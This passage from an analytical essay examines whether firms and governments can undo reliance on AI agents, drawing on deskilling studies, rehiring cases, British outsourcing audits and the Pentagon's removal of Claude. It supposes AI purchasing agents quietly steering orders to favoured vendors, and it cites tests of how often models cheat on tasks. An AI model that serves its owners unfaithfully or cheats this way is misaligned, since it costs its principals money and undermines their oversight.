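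There is little real evidence on whether drills preserve skills. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends more manual flying, but Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now". The Polish centres in effect rotated their doctors between working with AI and without it, and detection still fell, though rotation may have slowed the loss.

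Changing how the AI helps may work better. Park and colleagues report that in the high-school experiment, a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers removed the loss on the exam. The manufacturer could have trainees choose a vendor before they see the agent's choice. Placing easy orders by hand gives buyers little practice in spotting bad ones, so the manufacturer could also put deliberate mistakes in the agent's orders to see whether its buyers catch them.

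### Where the next experts come from

Practice maintains the skills of existing experts, but they eventually retire. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Missing Junior Loop," in which automating routine work removes the training that turns beginners into experts. Experts can add to the problem by recording what they know to train their AI replacements.

Firms may already be hiring fewer beginners. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found from American payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring in technology may explain some of this. The Next Web reported in 2026 that companies were hiring fewer novices. One would expect a fall in young people's employment to come before a shortage of experts, particularly if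 students also avoid trades they expect AI to take over, but it doesn't prove that a shortage will follow.

A shortage of experts would take years to appear. Suppose the manufacturer has ten expert buyers, one of whom retires every two years, and a trainee needs five years to become an expert. If it stops training people, it still has eight experts after four years and five after ten. If the owners decide in year 10 to return to human buying, their first new experts will be ready in year 15, and by then only two or three of the original ten will be left to teach trainees.

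The manufacturer could try to hire experts from other firms instead, but only if those firms had kept training them. Each firm has a reason to let its rivals pay for the training, because a buyer it has spent five years training can leave for a better offer.

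## Firms reorganized around AI, and firms that rehired people

A firm can usually cancel an AI subscription easily, but reorganising around AI is much harder to undo. A manufacturer could keep all ten of its expert buyers and still struggle to go back to human buying. Its ordering system may accept only requests that software has formatted, its vendors may send quotes straight to the agents, and the manager who ran the buying office may have left.

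### Why reorganisation is hard to reverse

Economists call two investments complementary when each makes the other worth more. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this idea to explain why electricity took so long to transform American factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove the machines through shafts and belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of factory power in 1900 and about half by 1920, nearly four decades after Edison opened his first power station in New York.

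David was explaining why adoption was slow, but the same history suggests which owners could have gone back to steam. An owner who had replaced only the engine could have connected a steam engine to the old shafts, but one with a new single-storey factory would have had to install shafts and belts and move every machine.

Computers followed a similar pattern. In a 2002 study of about 300 large American firms, the economists Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that firms with more computers tended to employ more educated people and let teams make more decisions. Firms that combined these changes were more productive than the separate changes would suggest. This is a correlation, so well-run firms may simply have done everything better. In related work with Shinkyu Yang, Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that each dollar of computers was associated with roughly ten dollars of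 stock-market value. They attributed this largely to new procedures and training, which accountants don't record as assets. If AI is similar, a firm that stopped using it would have to replace procedures and training worth far more than the fees it pays its supplier.

Complementary investments also make it hard to go back one step at a time. The table shows what purchasing might be worth to the manufacturer over five years, in millions of rupees, before subtracting any agency loss.

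| | Systems built for people | Systems built for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Human buyers | 90 | 50 |
| AI agents | 70 | 100 |

If the agency loss is 20 million, staying with the agents is worth 80 million. Owners get only 50 million if they rehire buyers but keep the new systems, or if they restore the old systems but keep the agents. They can gain only by doing both, which is worth 90 million less the cost of the move. If the move costs 5 million, they should go back, and if it costs 30 million, they should stay. Owners who try human buyers for a month on systems built for agents may wrongly conclude that people can no longer do the job.

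Firms may also not know all the work that the people they replaced were doing. Bussewitz (2026), in an Associated Press article about firms that rehire people they had replaced with AI, quotes Brooks Holtom, a professor of management, on firms that replace people without first understanding how their work gets done. Firms often keep poor records of the procedures for jobs such as bookkeeping. Betsy Summers of the research firm Forrester adds that employees do much useful work outside their job descriptions. A manager who ran the old office might remember some of this, but once that manager has gone, the owners may have nobody who can tell them what a human buying office would need or estimate its cost.

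### How far firms have gone

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has reorganized around AI more than most firms. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September 2026, and the code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to an October securities filing reported in TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line. DoNews' *Anthropic平台工程团队全面采用Claude编写代码*, an AI-written news brief and so weak evidence, reports that about 200 engineers on one team now concentrate on design, verification and quality, while agents write the code and repair tests.

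If Anthropic's engineers went back to writing code by hand at their 2024 pace, each would produce about 2 per cent of the present amount. The company would lose less than this figure suggests, because some of the extra code is probably worth little, but it would still have to hire people and give up some of its plans. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, by Anthropic's own measure. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in showing how much Claude can do.

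Comparable figures from other firms are older and lower. Google's chief executive said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that the share was 20 to 30 per cent in some of its projects. Both shares have probably risen since. Outside programming, Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Work AI Handed Back* that IBM's AI agent for personnel matters answers 94 per cent of employees' questions without passing them to a person.

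Most firms seem to have changed much less. In Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox*, only 27 per cent of technology leaders said AI was deeply integrated into their organisation's processes. When Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, only 20 per cent had cut staff because of AI. Most firms are therefore closer to the factory owner who had changed only the engine, and could still go back fairly easily.

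### What happens when the service stops

An outage takes AI away from every customer at once, but it may be a weak test of whether firms can manage without it. *It's not just you, Claude is down in confirmed partial outage* (Schoon, 2026) reported one such failure on 29 September 2026. It lasted about two hours, according to NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on September 29, 2026* (2026). NoCrash, which sells monitoring for automated workflows, says people who run such workflows often learn of an outage from a customer's complaint or from a backlog of failed jobs they find hours later.

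AI services from different companies can fail on the same day. On 3 September, users reported trouble with Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and OpenAI was trying to fix problems with fifteen of its services (Lyon, 2026, *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*). A firm that planned to switch suppliers in an emergency could not have relied on doing so that day.

These outages provide little evidence about returning to human work, because no firm rebuilds a department in response to a two-hour stoppage. The manufacturer can place its orders for consumables in the evening, while a firm that answers customers' calls may miss some. A stoppage of several weeks would be a much better test. Firms could still learn from short outages by recording which tasks their staff took over, how long those tasks took and which tasks waited.

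### Klarna, Ford and an Australian bank

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, is the best-known case of a firm returning to human staff, though only partly. In 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality", Finextra reported. Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers again.

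Siemiatkowski soon complained that headlines about a retreat from AI were wrong, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. Later figures support him. Customer Experience Dive reported that, by Klarna's third-quarter results in 2025, the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, 22 per cent more than at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million. It also reported that Siemiatkowski planned to keep reducing the number of employees and to offer human help as a "VIP experience". *AI rebounding* (Hong, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Klarna had hired a "small number" of skilled people to work directly on customer service.

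It is also unclear how many people Klarna dismissed. According to CX Foundation (2026), Siemiatkowski has said that nobody lost their job, and that the company bought less outsourced work and did not replace people who left. If he is right, Klarna may have kept more of its ability to return to human workers than the fall in its own staff suggests, because outsourcing companies presumably still employed people who could do the work.

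Ford's reversal was more substantial. The carmaker hired 350 veteran engineers. Many news reports in June 2026 said that it did so after its AI quality tools disappointed it, but *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) explains that it hired them over three years, some of them former employees and others from its suppliers. The engineers train younger staff and run compulsory weekly reviews to look for design faults before production starts.

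SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers* reports that Ford had relied increasingly on automated quality checks and assumed that AI with access to its design requirements would produce good cars. Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI* reports that the company had also failed to preserve what experienced engineers knew before many of them left. By mid-2024 recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year. Two years later it ranked first among mainstream brands in a survey of quality in the first three months of ownership, up from tenth the year before. It still recalled more cars than any other carmaker in America.

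But Ford kept using AI. The returning engineers reprogrammed its tools, and more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants still check connections on the assembly line. In *I'm Ford's VP of Vehicle Hardware Engineering* (Ghacham, 2026), the executive who had admitted the mistake describes how AI can see problems that people can't. In Hirschman's terms, this is closer to voice than to exit, since Ford used people to correct the AI. It could do this because enough engineers who knew the old work were still willing to come back.

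In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service staff, saying that an AI voice system had cut calls by 2,000 a week. Illingworth writes that the bank was actually offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. It withdrew the cuts within weeks, after a union challenged them. The bank admitted that it had not considered everything relevant and that the jobs were not redundant, according to Human Resources Director's *When AI redundancies backfire*. It still had the staff and the old procedures, so it could reverse the decision with little harm beyond embarrassment.

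### How common rehiring is

Bussewitz writes that it is hard to know how often such reversals happen, partly because firms that announced layoffs to please shareholders are reluctant to announce that they are hiring again.

Most of the available figures come from companies that may gain customers if employers come to believe that hasty layoffs often go wrong. SHL, whose survey Hong reports, sells tests for assessing staff. Robert Half is a recruitment and staffing company. Careerminds, which published *AI-led layoffs* (2026), sells workforce planning and helps dismissed employees find new jobs. Orgvue, whose survey TechIntelPro describes, sells workforce planning software, and Visier, the source for Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025), sells workforce analysis.

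| Company | Who or what it studied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SHL | More than 2,000 American and British adults, June and July 2026 | 16% said that AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back (19.1% in the US) |
| Robert Half | US hiring managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI, 2026 | 32% said their organisation had restored the same or similar jobs |
| Careerminds | 600 personnel managers who had made layoffs in the past year, February 2026 | Of firms with AI layoffs, 32.7% had refilled 25 to 50% of the jobs, and 35.6% had refilled more than half |
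| Orgvue | Organisations that had cut staff to get savings from AI | 32% had rehired |
| Visier | Records of 2.4 million employees at 142 firms, 2025 | About 5.3% of people laid off for any reason returned to the same employer |

The SHL figure is hard to believe. About 160 million people work in the United States, so 19.1 per cent would be about 30 million. Hong also reports that American employers cited AI in 54,836 announced job cuts in 2025 and in 121,401 from January to October 2026. SHL's figure would mean that employers had asked back more than 170 times as many people as they had said they were replacing. Employers don't announce every job cut or always admit that AI was the reason, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. More likely, the sample was unusual or many people counted something milder, such as a change of duties.

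Robert Half's figure of 32 per cent is more plausible but easy to misread. Robert Half applies it to organisations that had eliminated jobs after adopting AI, while Illingworth applies it to all American hiring managers. Even within the narrower group, some firms that restored jobs had reasons to hire besides AI's limits. Among managers who had restored jobs, 40 per cent said the work needed knowledge of the organisation that AI couldn't replace, but 39 per cent cited business growth.

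Visier's figure comes from staff records, so it does not depend on what managers remember or are willing to admit. It could be consistent with Robert Half's figure. If 100 firms each lay off 20 people, and 32 of those firms each take back three, then 32 per cent of the firms have rehired, but only 96 of the 2,000 people, or 4.8 per cent, have returned. Careerminds' results imply far more rehiring. If all the firms had cut the same number of jobs, they would have refilled at least 26 per cent of them. Some of the difference arises because Visier counts only people who return, while a firm can also refill a job with someone new. That may be enough for an owner who wants human buyers again, unless the job depends on knowing the firm.

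In September 2026 Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 employers would need to rehire 30 per cent of the people they had replaced with AI. It had also predicted that half of the firms that blamed AI for staff cuts would rehire by 2027, under different job titles. These forecasts don't settle the matter, and Gartner sells advice to the executives who make these decisions. Employers announced more than twice as many AI-related job cuts in the first ten months of 2026 as in the whole of 2025, so any rehiring has not reversed the overall trend.

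### How long it takes and what it costs

Among the personnel managers Careerminds surveyed, 52.1 per cent said their organisation had rehired within six months, and only 2.1 per cent said it had taken more than a year. But the survey covered people who had made layoffs in the previous twelve months, so it would have missed most of the slow cases. The jobs may also have been easy to fill, since the managers most often named entry-level jobs as the worst affected. Ford, by contrast, took three years to assemble its 350 engineers.

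In Careerminds' detailed figures, 30.9 per cent of organisations lost money by bringing back jobs cut in AI layoffs, 42.4 per cent broke even, and 26.7 per cent still came out ahead. This contradicts its headline claim that AI layoffs cost 75 per cent of organisations more than they saved. The detailed figures are managers' own estimates, and nobody seems to have used a firm's accounts to publish the full cost of bringing jobs back.

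People who come back may want better terms. *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) reports that in the SHL survey, 51 per cent of those whom AI had replaced wanted a substantial pay rise before returning, and 42 per cent wanted specific guarantees of job security. Employers may not pay all that they ask, but some rise is likely where few others can do the work. In Robert Half's *Two-thirds of U.S. employers plan to increase hiring* (2026), a survey of more than 2,000 American hiring managers, 58 per cent said qualified people were harder to find than a year earlier.

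A pay rise costs the owners more than a recruitment fee of the same size, because they pay it every year. Suppose the manufacturer's ten buyers each earned a million rupees a year and return for 20 per cent more. Over five years, the rise costs an extra 10 million. In the example where faithful agents were worth 100 million, human buyers were worth 90 million and the move cost 5 million, this raises the loss the owners would tolerate from 15 million to 25 million.

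### Why these firms turned back

Klarna, Ford and Commonwealth Bank returned work to people because AI did part of the job worse than they had expected. Illingworth attributes the reversals at Ford and the bank to both firms counting what the automation produced but overlooking what employees had been doing unnoticed. All three firms could see the problems in customers' complaints, faulty cars or calls that needed staff on overtime. These cases support the view that owners stop relying on AI when it performs badly, at least while they can still find people to do the work.

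These cases do not show what owners would do about an AI that did the job better than people but served its owners less faithfully. Suppose human buyers spend 100 rupees on a part, and agents could get it for 87 but steer some orders to favoured vendors, which adds 3. The part would still cost only 90, so the owners would sensibly keep the agents and try to stop the steering. Keeping them would not show that the owners were trapped.

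The informative case would be one in which the steering adds 15, raising the agents' cost to 102, more than the human buyers, but the parts arrive on time and no customer complains. Owners would discover the loss only by comparing prices with the market or with what a few human buyers could get. If a firm discovered the loss and returned to human buyers while its rivals kept their agents, this would be evidence for the optimists. If it could not correct the loss but kept its agents because it could not afford to rebuild its buying office, this would support the opposing view. The reported reversals include no case of either kind.

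## Governments that can no longer do or judge the work they buy

Governments outsourced work long before AI agents existed, and public auditors have calculated what some of those decisions cost. A contractor wants a profit, which an AI agent presumably does not. But a ministry that has transferred its experts to a contractor is in much the same position as a manufacturer that has let its purchasing staff go, except that the ministry can't close down.

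### The hollow state

*Governing the Hollow State* (Milward and Provan, 2000) uses the term "hollow state" for the growing use of third parties, often non-profits, to deliver social services and act in the state's name. In parts of the United States, companies and charities run the whole public mental health system, and the state does little more than award the main contract. Milward wrote in *Can Public Policy Survive Without Government?* (Government Executive, 2015) that one could wander around such systems for days without meeting a government employee who delivers care.

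In *The increasingly hollow state*, Milward (2014) measured hollowness by the number of steps between taxpayers' money and its use. A ministry that employs a nurse is one step from the patient. If it pays a company that pays a charity that employs the nurse, it is three steps away and the service is harder to manage.

Milward found that contractors providing hollow services perform reasonably well if the arrangement is stable, the government deals with one lead contractor, and there is enough money for the number of people served. He worries that governments don't do the planning these conditions require.

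### How a government stops being a smart buyer

Kettl (1994), in *Sharing Power*, argued that the US government had often bought badly because it was a poor judge of private markets. He wanted it to become a "smart buyer". Kettl (2016), in *Contracting Fairness*, told Congress that this involves specifying clearly what to buy, choosing good suppliers and checking what they deliver. He warned that a government relying too heavily on contractors for long-term work could lose the capacity to support that work.

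Governments usually lose this ability gradually. Experienced staff leave or move to the contractor, and those who remain manage the contract instead of doing the job. After some years they can't tell whether a price or a timetable is reasonable, so they rely on the contractor's own figures. When the contract ends, they can't describe the work well enough for a rival to bid, so they renew it. By the next renewal, more of the people who remember the work have retired.

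Background checks on American officials are a partial example. In 1996 the Office of Personnel Management turned its own investigators into a private company, USIS, and bought the checks from it. Kettl told Congress that part of the company's pay depended on how many clearances it approved, and that it had long certified investigations as complete when they were not. USIS helped with the final quality reviews until 2014, when the agency reserved them for its own employees. USIS lost its contracts later that year, and other contractors struggled to absorb the work. The backlog reached about 725,000 cases in 2018, though stricter checks also added to it.

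Steven Kelman, a scholar of public management, disagrees with part of this account. In *Remaking Federal Procurement*, he argues that a government does not need to know how to produce what it buys. He says it needs people who can plan a purchase, pick a supplier and run the contract, and that these skills differ from those needed to build computers or train the unemployed. His argument is convincing for school buses, which many firms make and any city can inspect, but less so for a system that only one supplier understands.

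### Britain's tax computers

Britain's tax authority, now HMRC, had already outsourced its computing when it gave the work to Capgemini in 2004 under the Aspire contract. Most of the IT staff and equipment went to Capgemini, according to Campaign4Change's *Aspire* (2016). The National Audit Office's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014) estimated that HMRC would spend £10.4 billion on the contract by 2017. HMRC had used a figure of £4.1 billion to evaluate Capgemini's bid.

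Most of the increase paid for more work, so it was not agency loss. Merging the computers of two departments cost £1 billion, additional projects and services cost £3 billion, and a three-year extension cost £2.3 billion. Under the contract, HMRC also collected about £500 billion a year with few serious failures, and its operating costs fell by 30 per cent in seven years.

The suppliers' profits give a rough idea of how much HMRC may have overpaid. According to Campaign4Change, their margin was 15.8 per cent, while the original model assumed 12.3 per cent. On the £7.9 billion HMRC had paid by March 2014, the difference is about £280 million. The loss could be larger, because suppliers without competitors may let their costs rise as well as their profits, or smaller, since HMRC believed the margins were normal for the industry.

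Competitive bidding would have helped to settle the matter, but HMRC did not put any significant part of the contract out to tender after 2004. When comparisons with other buyers showed it was paying above market rates, it used them to negotiate savings instead. Between 2007 and 2009, under pressure to cut spending, it also gave up its rights to open services to competition and to share in unexpectedly high profits.

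The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC had depended too much on its suppliers' technical ability between 2004 and 2012, and that this limited how well it could manage the contract commercially. This is evidence against Kelman's view, at least for complicated systems, because HMRC's negotiators needed colleagues who understood the computers.

### What it cost to take the work back

HMRC began to loosen the contract in 2012. By late 2014 it planned to leave Aspire completely by June 2017 and bring up to 3,100 of the suppliers' staff in-house. Capgemini provisionally agreed, but the exit became harder when another department announced that it was extending its own IT contract. The Cabinet Office had said that departments should not extend such contracts without a compelling case, and Capgemini argued that the government had changed its position. According to the National Audit Office's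 *Replacing the Aspire contract* (2016), Capgemini demanded extensions for some services in return for releasing others early.

HMRC settled for a slower exit. It would keep some services with the old suppliers until 2020, put others out to competition and run the rest itself. It expected the change to cost up to £700 million and eventually save about £200 million a year, mostly by removing or reducing the suppliers' margins and overheads. At that rate, the savings would cover the cost in three and a half years.

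The exit cost also puts a rough limit on the overpayment HMRC could sensibly have tolerated. Spread over ten years and ignoring interest, £700 million is £70 million a year, or about a tenth of Aspire's annual cost. If HMRC had expected to save less than that by leaving, it would have done better to keep overpaying.

HMRC could take services back partly because it could hire the people who already ran them. The first 228 moved in December 2015 to a company that HMRC had set up to employ them. They knew old systems that few others understood, so HMRC had to offer them enough to stay. It still found a 25 per cent skills gap in its IT workforce.

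HMRC said that all Aspire contracts would end by June 2022, but Data Center Dynamics later reported that HMRC had awarded £591 million to three of the same suppliers without competition. In June 2025 HMRC gave Fujitsu another £220 million. The applications ran in Fujitsu's own data centres, and nobody else could take over until HMRC had moved them, according to HMRC's *Data Centre Services & Project Services* (2025). A month later HMRC added £107 million to a Capgemini contract. Changing supplier was "not feasible for technical reasons", according to its *Retained Core Business Services (CBP)* (2025).

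These explanations may overstate the difficulty, because HMRC needed such a reason to avoid a competition lawfully. HMRC also described the Fujitsu contract as a bridge to new arrangements, but it was still paying for parts of its exit 13 years after the exit began.

### Probation companies that failed

Probation officers supervise people who are serving sentences outside prison or were recently released. In England and Wales, 35 local trusts did this work until the Ministry of Justice dissolved them. From February 2015, eight mainly private suppliers ran 21 companies that supervised low- and medium-risk offenders, while a new public service supervised high-risk ones.

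The ministry had never understood well how the trusts worked, according to the National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019). It therefore had a smart-buyer problem from the start, and it had dissolved the bodies that could have helped. It wrote loose contracts to encourage new ideas, then struggled to hold the companies to them. Part of the companies' pay depended on reducing reoffending, but the figures took two years to arrive and also reflected things the companies didn't control, such as housing.

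The ministry had modelled a 2 per cent fall in the companies' work, but two years into the contracts the companies had between 16 and 48 per cent less work than expected. They had bid hoping for combined profits of £269 million, and by March 2018 they faced losses of £294 million. The ministry feared that several would fail at once, so it decided to end the contracts 14 months early. One owner, Working Links, collapsed in February 2019, and the ministry used a plan it had already prepared to move Working Links' staff and services to another probation company.

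Rescuing and ending the contracts cost at least £467 million more than the original terms required, although the total bill of up to £2.3 billion was below the £3.7 billion first expected. The companies met 53 per cent of their targets on average, while the public service met 94 per cent of its own. The comparison is imperfect because the two supervised different offenders.

In June 2021, about three years after it decided to end the contracts, the ministry brought all probation work back under public control. Unlike HMRC, it had the advantage that its own employees were already doing part of the work. But the public probation service was already short of about 930 staff in 2018, before it took on the companies' cases.

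Performance then got worse. The service met half of its targets in the first nine months and 26 per cent in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025). Inspectors judged that officers had properly assessed the risk of harm in 28 per cent of cases in 2024, down from 60 per cent in 2018–19, though inspection methods changed in between. In 2024 managers discovered that they had underestimated how many staff supervision needed by about 5,400, and that the service had been working with roughly half the people it required.

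These figures don't prove that the return was a mistake, because the pandemic, early releases from prison and a larger share of high-risk cases all made the job harder. But they suggest that a public service can badly misjudge its own work even when its own employees do it. A minister comparing AI agents with human staff should therefore count only the staff the service actually has.

### Where outsourcing works

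Outsourcing has often saved money on simpler work. The Institute for Government's *Government is guilty of repeated outsourcing failures* summarises a 2019 review by a British think tank, which found significant savings and benefits in waste collection, cleaning, catering and maintenance. Civil Service World's *Perms secs urged to take charge of outsourcing to address 'repeated failures'* reported that the first contracts often cut annual operating costs by around 20 per cent without lowering quality. The think tank found no evidence for some politicians' claims that outsourcing could still save 20 to 30 per cent. The evidence for IT and personnel work was mixed, according to Holyrood.

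Competition can also improve the services a government provides itself. Sasse (2019) points to prisons, where in-house providers became more efficient once they had to compete with private ones. The threat of replacement can therefore motivate a government's own staff as well as its contractors.

Residents notice within days if nobody collects the rubbish, and another firm can take over with ordinary lorries. It is much harder to notice when an officer misjudges an offender's risk or a tax system costs more than it should. If AI agents follow the same pattern, governments can delegate tasks like rubbish collection fairly safely and should be more careful with tasks like the other two.

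*Government outsourcing*, a later report from the Institute for Government, says a government should consider taking a service back when the market is unhealthy, when it needs to change the service often, when it needs to join the service to another, or when it lacks the commercial skills to manage a contract. But a government that can't manage a contractor may not be able to run the service either.

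Governments can regain the skill of buying well, though. Kettl found that poor contract management was a problem in half of the 32 areas on the US government's official list of programmes at high risk of waste and fraud. Over 25 years, 24 areas had come off the list, and better contract management was essential in half of those cases.

### Fewer staff and more AI

The British probation service now hopes that technology will help it cope with the staff it has. Even after recruitment, it expected to be at least 3,150 people short of the 15,000 it needed for supervision, and it aimed to close the gap by March 2027, according to the Probation Institute's *Efficiency and resilience of the Probation Service*. In 2025 it set out to cut workloads by 25 per cent, partly by simplifying procedures and supervising some offenders less. It has also developed an AI tool that transcribes conversations to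 reduce officers' paperwork.

Here AI would do some of the work of people the service never managed to hire. This can create the same dependence as layoffs without anyone announcing a job cut. A transcription tool adds little dependence, since officers can go back to taking notes. Software that assessed offenders' risk would add much more, because new officers might never learn to assess risk themselves.

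The National Audit Office found that managers had accepted a high level of risk for these changes without setting clear thresholds for how much disruption the service could bear, so they had not worked out their tolerated loss. In May 2026, the Public Accounts Committee, Parliament's spending watchdog, called the government's response inadequate on four of five recommendations, including one on digital risk assessment, in its *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Ministry of Justice* (2026).

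In the United States, the Trump administration dismissed large numbers of federal employees in 2025. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer their models to federal agencies for $1 for a year. When the Pentagon later removed Claude, it changed suppliers rather than going back to human staff. An agency can benefit from a cheap offer if it keeps people who can judge the results and compare suppliers when the price goes up. Cutting those people may cost more than it saves. Potts, in *Broken Buying*, cites research on infrastructure contracts which found that costs depend on the capacity of the transport department buying the work, as well as on competition among builders.

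None of this establishes that agencies used AI to replace the people they dismissed. No one seems to have yet audited a public body that handed a whole function to AI agents and then tried to take it back.

### Rules that keep people available

Some laws and policies give people access to a human. The European Union's data protection law restricts important decisions made by computers alone and, in some cases, lets people demand that a human intervene. In a March 2024 memo, the White House budget office told federal agencies to let people opt out of certain AI decisions for a human alternative where practicable. The memo that replaced it in April 2025 kept requirements for human oversight and appeals but dropped the opt-out.

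These rules protect individuals but preserve only a little of the state's ability to do without AI. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to decide a million claims a year, and 1 per cent of claimants ask for a human review. The office needs enough staff for 10,000 reviews, far too few to decide the other 990,000 claims. The reviewers may also see only the AI's summary of each case, and so never practise gathering evidence.

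A rule that made the office decide a random 5 per cent of claims entirely by hand would preserve more. That would be 50,000 claims a year, enough for experienced staff to stay in practice and train others. The office could also compare their decisions with the AI's on similar claims, so it would not have to rely on the supplier to tell it how well the system was working.

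## Changing AI supplier or going back to an older model

A benefits office with too few people to decide its claims by hand can still switch to a rival supplier's AI or return to an earlier version of the model it already uses. Neither option requires much human skill at deciding claims, so either could limit agency loss long after the experienced staff have left.

### What a second supplier is worth

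In the earlier example, the manufacturer's owners would tolerate an agency loss of up to 40 million rupees once rivals had cut their prices, because closing was then their best exit. Suppose a second supplier offers equally capable agents, and switching to them costs 4 million. If those agents are faithful, the owners should switch once their loss from the current agents exceeds 4 million.

The second supplier is worth less if its agents share some of the same faults. If the new agents would cause half the present loss, switching saves only the other half, so it pays only when the present loss is above 8 million. If they would cause nine-tenths of it, the threshold rises to 40 million, and the owners are no better protected than if closing were their only option.

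AI models share faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one test set, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. But models differ greatly in how often they cheat. In tests published in the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on 0.8 per cent of its tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 on 4.1 per cent and Grok 4.7 on 50.9 per cent. Changing supplier therefore gives an owner a good chance of getting agents that cheat less, but not of avoiding misjudgements that other suppliers' models share.

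### Why the Pentagon dropped Claude

The best-documented change of AI supplier is the US Department of Defense's removal of Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

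Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said the department had many other vendors to choose from, and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for firms from hostile countries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat implies that the department can't do without Claude, which seems inconsistent with the first threat's implication that it can.

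Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). (Some accounts date the designation to 27 February, when Hegseth announced it online.)

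This resembles the case in Clark and colleagues' game where the customer leaves because the supplier would rather lose it than give way.

### Seven months of moving

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to the software company Palantir said that installing a different model on a classified network is simple. Replacing everything that people have built around the old model is slow. Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office on such a network takes months.

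Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified networks. But on 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic tools being used in operations against Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

Two days later a Reuters report, carried by Air Force Times, described resistance among staff and contractors. Some delayed replacing Claude because they were still using it to build automated routines, and developers disliked losing the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. One official said that staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it. People were again using Microsoft Excel for some searches of large datasets.

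Palantir faced a larger job because its Maven system, which analyzes intelligence and helps select targets, used many prompts and routines built with Anthropic's coding tool. According to one source, Palantir would have to switch to another model and rebuild parts of the software. Joe Saunders, who runs a security company that works for the government, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

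Contractors also had to choose between rebuilding around another supplier at once and removing Claude in a way that would let them return quickly if the dispute ended. The head of technology at one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Dixit's analysis suggests that waiting can be sensible when leaving is expensive to reverse. Smaller firms moved faster. An investor told CNBC that ten defence start-ups in his portfolio were already replacing Claude in their defence work, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

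*The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. By 26 August it had removed 90 per cent of Anthropic's products, according to *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* (BFM.ru). The 180 days ran out on 2 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the change, also put the figure at about 90 per cent and expected to finish that month. Both figures are round and may measure different things, but removing the last tenth seems to have been slow.

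On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Early in October, Pentagon officials told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, seven months after the order to remove them.

### Where the accounts conflict

Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". But *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) reports that, according to the BBC's sources, the armed forces were still using Claude for intelligence work until early October, including in operations against Iran. The BBC's story, in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), says the department's intelligence analysts used Claude through Maven. Perhaps Palantir had moved the main system while some units kept older routines running, but nobody has publicly explained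 the difference. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) notes that nobody has explained the missed deadline either.

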